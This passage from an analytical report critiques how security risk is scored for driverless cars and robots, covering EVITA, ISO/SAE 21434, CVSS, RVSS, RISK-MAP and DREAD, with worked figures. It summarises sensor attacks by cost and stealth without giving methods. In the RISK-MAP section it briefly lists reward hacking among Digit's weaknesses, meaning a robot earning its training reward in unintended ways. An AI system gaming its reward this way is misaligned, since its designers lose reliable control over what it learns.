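The formula treats an alarm as if it prevented harm, but an alarm helps only if the car or driver responds in time. In another simulated attack, the position signal froze, and the car strayed up to 64 metres from its path. The best detector flagged about two thirds of the data, so the adjusted risk was only 2.35. A company with a threshold of 3 could ignore this attack, even if its cars had no safe response to the alarm.

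### Ratings without a driver

EVITA includes controllability in its safety ratings. The controllability scale runs from C1, where an average person's reaction can avoid an accident, to C4, where nobody can avoid it. The resulting risk levels run from R0 to R7+, which marks hazards unlikely to be acceptable. Abouelnaga and Jakobs apply EVITA to false speed-limit messages that make drivers slow down. They rate controllability C2 because a sensible driver could avoid an accident. The easiest version of the attack gets R5.

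For a car without a driver, an analyst would have to reconsider the C2 rating by judging whether the car could recognise the false message and respond safely. If it couldn't, the analyst might have to choose C4. Benyahya, Lenard and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment Methodologies*, consider EVITA suitable only up to Level 2, where a driver must stay attentive. They consider HEAVENS suitable up to Level 3, where a person must still be ready to take over, because its developers tested it on a speed limiter that needs a driver.

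HEAVENS has no controllability factor. It combines safety, financial, operational and privacy effects into one number, so its result is hard to read as a measure of injury. In Abouelnaga and Jakobs's speed-limit example, light or moderate injuries contribute only 10 of the 210 weighted points, but the overall impact is still rated major, mainly because of the financial and operational effects.

ISO/SAE 21434 also leaves controllability out of its basic rating, but it rates safety separately from other effects. If a crash could be fatal, the safety impact is severe whether or not an attentive driver could have prevented it. This is a cautious assumption for a car with a driver, but it means the rating can't show that the same attack is more dangerous without one. NHTSA's ratings of lane-centering faults did show such a difference.

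Other methods are meant to fill this gap. TARA+, designed for Level 3, accounts for whether the driver or the automated system can control the situation. VeRA also includes human control but gives it the same value at Levels 3, 4 and 5, even though a Level 3 car relies on a person as its fallback and a Level 5 car never does.

TARA 2.0 adds the automation level to the five feasibility factors. In one of its examples, an attacker puts false satellite positions on the car's internal network. The feasibility is medium for a Level 4 car, because an operator in the car or at a remote station might intervene, and high for a Level 5 car. If the impact were severe, the standard's matrix would give a risk value of 4 for the Level 4 car and 5 for the Level 5 car.

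The result changes in a sensible direction, but the attack takes the same effort in both cars. An operator who watches the vehicle might stop someone from tampering with it, which would affect feasibility, while taking over after the car has started to swerve affects controllability. Combining feasibility and controllability makes it harder to tell whether a company should keep attackers out or give the car a better way to recover.

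A remote operator also deserves credit only for hazards that develop slowly enough, which the Cruise crash did not.

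## Scores for sensor attacks and robot vulnerabilities

ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't cover robots, and its feasibility ratings don't work well for sensor attacks that use posters or lasers. Researchers have proposed other scores for sensor attacks and robot vulnerabilities, and security companies already grade robot software flaws with a general-purpose system. These methods measure different things, and several leave out injury.

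### How likely attackers are to use a sensor attack

In *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty and Chen (2024) scored physical attacks on perception. They sorted the attacks in 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 into eight types, then rated each type high, medium or low for deployability (how easily someone can set up the attack), stealth and cost. A rating that favours the attacker counts as 1, a medium rating as 2/3 and an unfavourable one as 1/3. Each type's score is the product of its three ratings.

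| Attack | Deployability | Stealth | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage covering a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped 3D object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Projected light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
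| Sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

A printed image is an ordinary picture of, for example, a car or a pedestrian, and an attacker could pass it off as a roadside advertisement. A patch looks more suspicious because its pattern resembles noise. The laser equipment costs about $10,000, is hard to carry and is visible to everyone on the street.

Chakraborty and Chen call the result "daily-life risk", but they define it as the likelihood that attackers will use a given type of attack. It has no term for severity, so a poster that makes a car brake on an empty street scores the same as one that makes it brake in front of a lorry.

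The researchers proposed seven metrics but used only three. The other four are the attacker's knowledge, the attack's success rate, its robustness to weather and lighting, and whether anyone has tested it on a whole vehicle. Including the success rate would change the ranking considerably. Patches came second, but patches meant to hide objects worked in only 6.67% of the tests on production cars. Multiplying the patch's score by that rate gives about 0.044, close to the 0.037 that the laser would score if it always worked. The three-level scale can't represent such a low success rate because its lowest rating is 1/3. On that scale, the patch would still score 0.22, six times as much as the laser. A single score for all patches also can't represent the posters that made two production cars display false signs in 97% of runs.

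People may try an unreliable attack if it requires only a sheet of paper, so the failures don't prove that the ranking is wrong. But the stealth rating may not suit every attacker. A traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet would score 1 × 1/3 × 1 = 0.33, half as much as a patch, because it is conspicuous. The protesters in San Francisco used cones anyway, and a protest generally benefits from being seen.

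Chakraborty and Chen treat each value as the probability that attackers use a method given one of its properties, and multiply these values to get the probability given all of them. Taken literally, the printed image's score of 1 means that attackers are certain to use it. The multiplication would be wrong even if the probabilities were accurate and the properties independent. Suppose that attackers use 10% of all known methods, 20% of the cheap ones and 20% of the stealthy ones. For a method that is both cheap and stealthy, multiplying gives 4%, which is lower than the 10% for all methods, even though each property makes attackers more likely to use a method.

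Adding a metric can also never raise a score. An attack rated medium on everything scores 0.30 with three metrics and 0.06 with seven. The ranking of attacks also depends on the values assigned to the ratings. If a medium rating counted as 1/2, camouflage would drop to 0.25, below the 3D object. Chakraborty and Chen acknowledge that their values are subjective and plan a user study to replace them.

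In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz suggest a more practical way to judge whether someone could use a patch on a traffic sign. They separate reproducibility (whether another person can recreate the attack from the published description or code) from applicability (whether an attacker can carry it out in real conditions). The team that tested production cars had trouble with reproducibility because none of the three original attacks came with code. Hamon and Junklewitz define risk as likelihood multiplied by impact, but warn that there is often too little test data to quantify either.

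### CVSS and human safety

CVSS, the general scale for software flaws, runs from 0 to 10. Version 3 adds a number for how easily someone can exploit a flaw to a number for what the exploit does to the system's data and services:

score = exploitability + impact

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The total is capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. This formula applies when the damage stays within the vulnerable system, and a slightly different one applies when it spreads.

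Exploitability includes the access class. The table gives the score for a flaw that lets an attacker take complete control of a computer without a password or a mistake by the owner.

| Access class | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 3.89 | 5.87 | 9.8 |
| Adjacent | 2.84 | 5.87 | 8.8 |
| Local | 2.52 | 5.87 | 8.4 |
| Physical | 0.91 | 5.87 | 6.8 |

Because CVSS adds its exploitability and impact subscores, a flaw that is hard to reach but very damaging can still get a moderate score. If CVSS multiplied them, the flaw that requires physical access would score less than a quarter as high as the one that can be exploited over a network.

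FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for CVSS version 4.0, scores remote flaws higher because more people can probably reach them. It tells analysts to assume that the attacker already knows the system well, so the months Valasek and Miller spent studying the Jeep would not lower a score, but the automotive attack-potential method gives that time a lot of weight. CVSS has a separate, optional rating for whether working attack code is public or in use.

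A version 3 score, such as the 9.8 that Universal Robots gave a flaw in its own product in 2026, doesn't include a rating for injury. Version 4.0 has two ways to record danger to people. The manufacturer can add a safety rating as supplementary information, which doesn't affect the score. The robot's operator can enter a safety rating that changes the score for a particular site.

The operator should use the safety rating if an exploit could predictably cause at least a major injury, so a broken arm and several deaths get the same rating. It makes sense to leave this decision to the operator because the same robot arm may be harmless behind a fence and dangerous beside a worker. But FIRST notes that manufacturers and public databases typically publish only the base score, which excludes human safety. A factory that relies on the published score may therefore overlook the danger to people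 near the robot.

*Safety Impact*, by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, has a more detailed scale. Its four levels of physical harm are minor injuries, major injuries, one death and several deaths. It also covers financial, environmental and psychological harm. A flaw gets the highest level it reaches for any type of harm, so a low financial rating doesn't reduce a severe rating for injury. The disadvantage is that a flaw likely to bankrupt several people gets the same level as one that seriously injures someone.

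The scale also includes a measure similar to controllability. The level is lowest if the operator can easily keep the system safe, higher if this takes the operator's full attention, and higher still if the operator is unable to do it. An analyst could use this measure to show that the same flaw is more dangerous in a car without a driver.

### The Robot Vulnerability Scoring System

*Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS), an adaptation of CVSS version 3 for robots. RVSS first changes the access classes. CVSS gives physical access a low value of 0.2, which suits a server in a locked room but not a robot in an airport. RVSS uses 0.62 for physical access to a robot in a public place, 0.4 for a robot that only staff can reach, and 0.2 for an isolated one. The value for an adjacent network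 is also 0.62. An attack that needs two kinds of access gets the product of their values.

RVSS also adds a safety term to the impact formula. The term is 1.2 × 0.15 if the flaw could harm the robot's surroundings and 1.2 × 0.35 if it could harm people. RVSS multiplies exploitability by a factor based on the flaw's age, from 1.0 for a new flaw to 1.5 for one reported more than three years ago.

The Robotis flaw, which lets anyone who can connect to the robot control its joints, shows the effect of these changes.

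| | CVSS version 3 | RVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Network: 0.85 | Adjacent network and restricted physical: 0.62 × 0.4 = 0.248 |
| Age multiplier | None | 1.2 |
| Exploitability | 3.89 | 1.36 |
| Safety term | None | 0.18 |
| Impact | 5.18 | 6.33 |
| Score | 9.1 | 7.7 |

The lower score is reasonable. These are mostly toys and educational robots that rarely connect to remote networks, and someone usually has to add a wireless part before an attacker can reach them that way. In a robot with the same access but enough strength to hurt people, the flaw would score 9.3. (The paper gives the age multiplier for a flaw this old as 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 in different places, but only 1.2 produces its score of 7.7.)

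Access still affects the score slightly more than danger to people does. For a new flaw that is otherwise easy to exploit, changing from isolated physical access to remote network access adds about 3.0 points, while changing from no danger to danger to people adds 2.7. An old flaw may be easier to exploit because more people know about it, but the designers chose the age multiplier partly to penalise manufacturers for slow repairs, so it does not reflect ease of attack alone.

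The cap at 10 hides other differences. A flaw in the VGo, a slow telepresence robot, scores 8.8 under CVSS and 10 under RVSS, although the researchers thought the robot posed little danger. A flaw in Universal Robots' industrial arms also scores 10, but it could let an attacker disable the safety mechanisms entirely. RVSS can't distinguish the two flaws because it adds safety to a formula whose result was already close to the maximum.

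### RISK-MAP

RISK-MAP measures how well a whole robot is defended instead of grading one flaw. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici used it to compare three humanoids, based on public documents and a typical use of each robot. They started with 39 attacks from the research literature and gave each a weight:

weight = likelihood × impact

Both numbers run from 0 to 1. An impact of 0.4 means loss of function, 0.8 means a risk to people or property, and 1.0 means a catastrophic failure. Attacks that don't apply to a particular robot get a weight of zero.

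Next they estimated how far each of 35 defences could stop each attack and how fully the robot's maker had implemented it. The product of these estimates is the defence's coverage, *e*. Several defences against one attack combine as

total coverage = 1 − (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × …

The robot's score is the weighted average of coverage across all the attacks. A higher score means better protection.

| Robot | Score | Main weaknesses |
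|---|---|---|
| Digit | 79.5% ± 3.2% | Reward hacking, interference with the timing of its software |
| G1 EDU | 48.9% ± 4.1% | Unauthorised commands, tampering with running software and with models |
| Pepper | 39.9% ± 2.8% | Replayed messages, denial of service, memory errors |

In reward hacking, a robot learns to earn its training reward in a way its designers didn't intend. It can happen without an attacker, so part of Digit's score concerns accidents.

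The coverage formula assumes that the defences work independently. Under that assumption, ten defences that each stop 25% of attempts would together stop 94%. But if all ten ran on the same computer, an attacker who took it over might disable them all at once, and the true figure could be close to zero.

An average can also hide a dangerous gap. Suppose one attack is catastrophic but unlikely (1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10) and another is minor but likely (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18). A robot that fully blocked the second attack but had no defence against the first would score 64%, better than the G1 or Pepper.

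To test how much their own uncertainty mattered, Surve and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times with random changes of up to 25% to the inputs. The scores hardly changed. This is some reassurance that no single estimate determines the result, but random errors tend to cancel out over so many attacks and defences. A consistent error would affect every run, as would happen if a company's documents exaggerated all its defences.

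The researchers also scored cascades, in which an attack on one part of a robot spreads to others. They divided the robot into seven layers, including sensing, data processing, decision-making and applications, and estimated how easily trouble passes between each pair. For a path through three layers,

cascade risk = strength of first link × strength of second link × attack weight × share left undefended

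The last term multiplies the undefended shares of all three layers. Digit's path from data processing through decision-making to applications scored about 0.113. Pepper's path from sensing through data processing to decision-making scored about 0.078. Digit had the higher of these two cascade scores despite having the best overall protection. The scores don't show how often an attack would make a robot move dangerously. They are not probabilities, and none of the three recurring paths that the researchers highlight ends in the physical layer, which contains the motors.

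Surve and colleagues warn against using the overall scores to rank very different robots, because a simpler robot may score well just by lacking a vulnerable part. They recommend RISK-MAP mainly for finding weaknesses within one robot. The scores also don't rank robots by danger, because the impact values depend on the attack, not the robot, so taking over a heavy robot counts the same as taking over a light one. Pepper's low score means it is poorly defended, but it could still be less able to injure someone than a better-defended robot.

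### Averages in a DREAD table

DREAD is an older method that averages five ratings: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to 42 threats to autonomous vehicles, with ratings from 1 to 4. Three of the printed averages are wrong. The largest error is for an attack on the car's modem, where the printed average is 2.6 but the ratings average 3.2. The rows below are correct.

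| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud data breach | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Misleading visual input | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Braking system hijack | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Steering manipulation | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.4 |

Misleading visual input ranks above a braking hijack even though its damage rating is lower, mainly because it is easier to discover. Damage is one of five equally weighted ratings, so raising it from 1 to 4 adds only 0.6 to the average. A threat with the lowest damage rating and the highest rating for everything else would score 3.4, the same as the braking hijack.

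The damage ratings are hard to interpret. Stealing a database is rated 4 and taking control of the steering is rated 3, perhaps because the researchers were counting lost data and privacy as well as injury. Thirty-four of the 42 threats have the maximum damage rating, so their order depends almost entirely on the other four ratings. Wong Paz and colleagues consider the score for smashing a car's sensors relatively high, but they expect such attacks to be rare because they are loud and obvious, and DREAD has no rating for how likely someone is to try an attack.

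All these methods do arithmetic with ordinal ratings, which rank things but don't measure the distance between them. A damage rating of 4 is worse than a 3, but nobody has established that the gap is the same as between a 2 and a 1. If the top damage level counted as 10, because a death is far worse than an injury, the braking hijack would average 4.6 and the misleading visual input would stay at 3.8. This would reverse their order, even though their ranking by damage alone would be unchanged.

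Multiplication has the same weakness, as the camouflage and the 3D object showed. A matrix like the one in the automotive standard avoids the arithmetic because a company decides directly how to treat each combination of harm and feasibility. The categories are still subjective, but the company can require every potentially fatal attack to be rated at or above a certain risk level.

FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to include the ratings behind it, so a reader can sort flaws by harm first and access second. For a robot, this works only if someone has rated the harm to people separately, because the base ratings don't include it.
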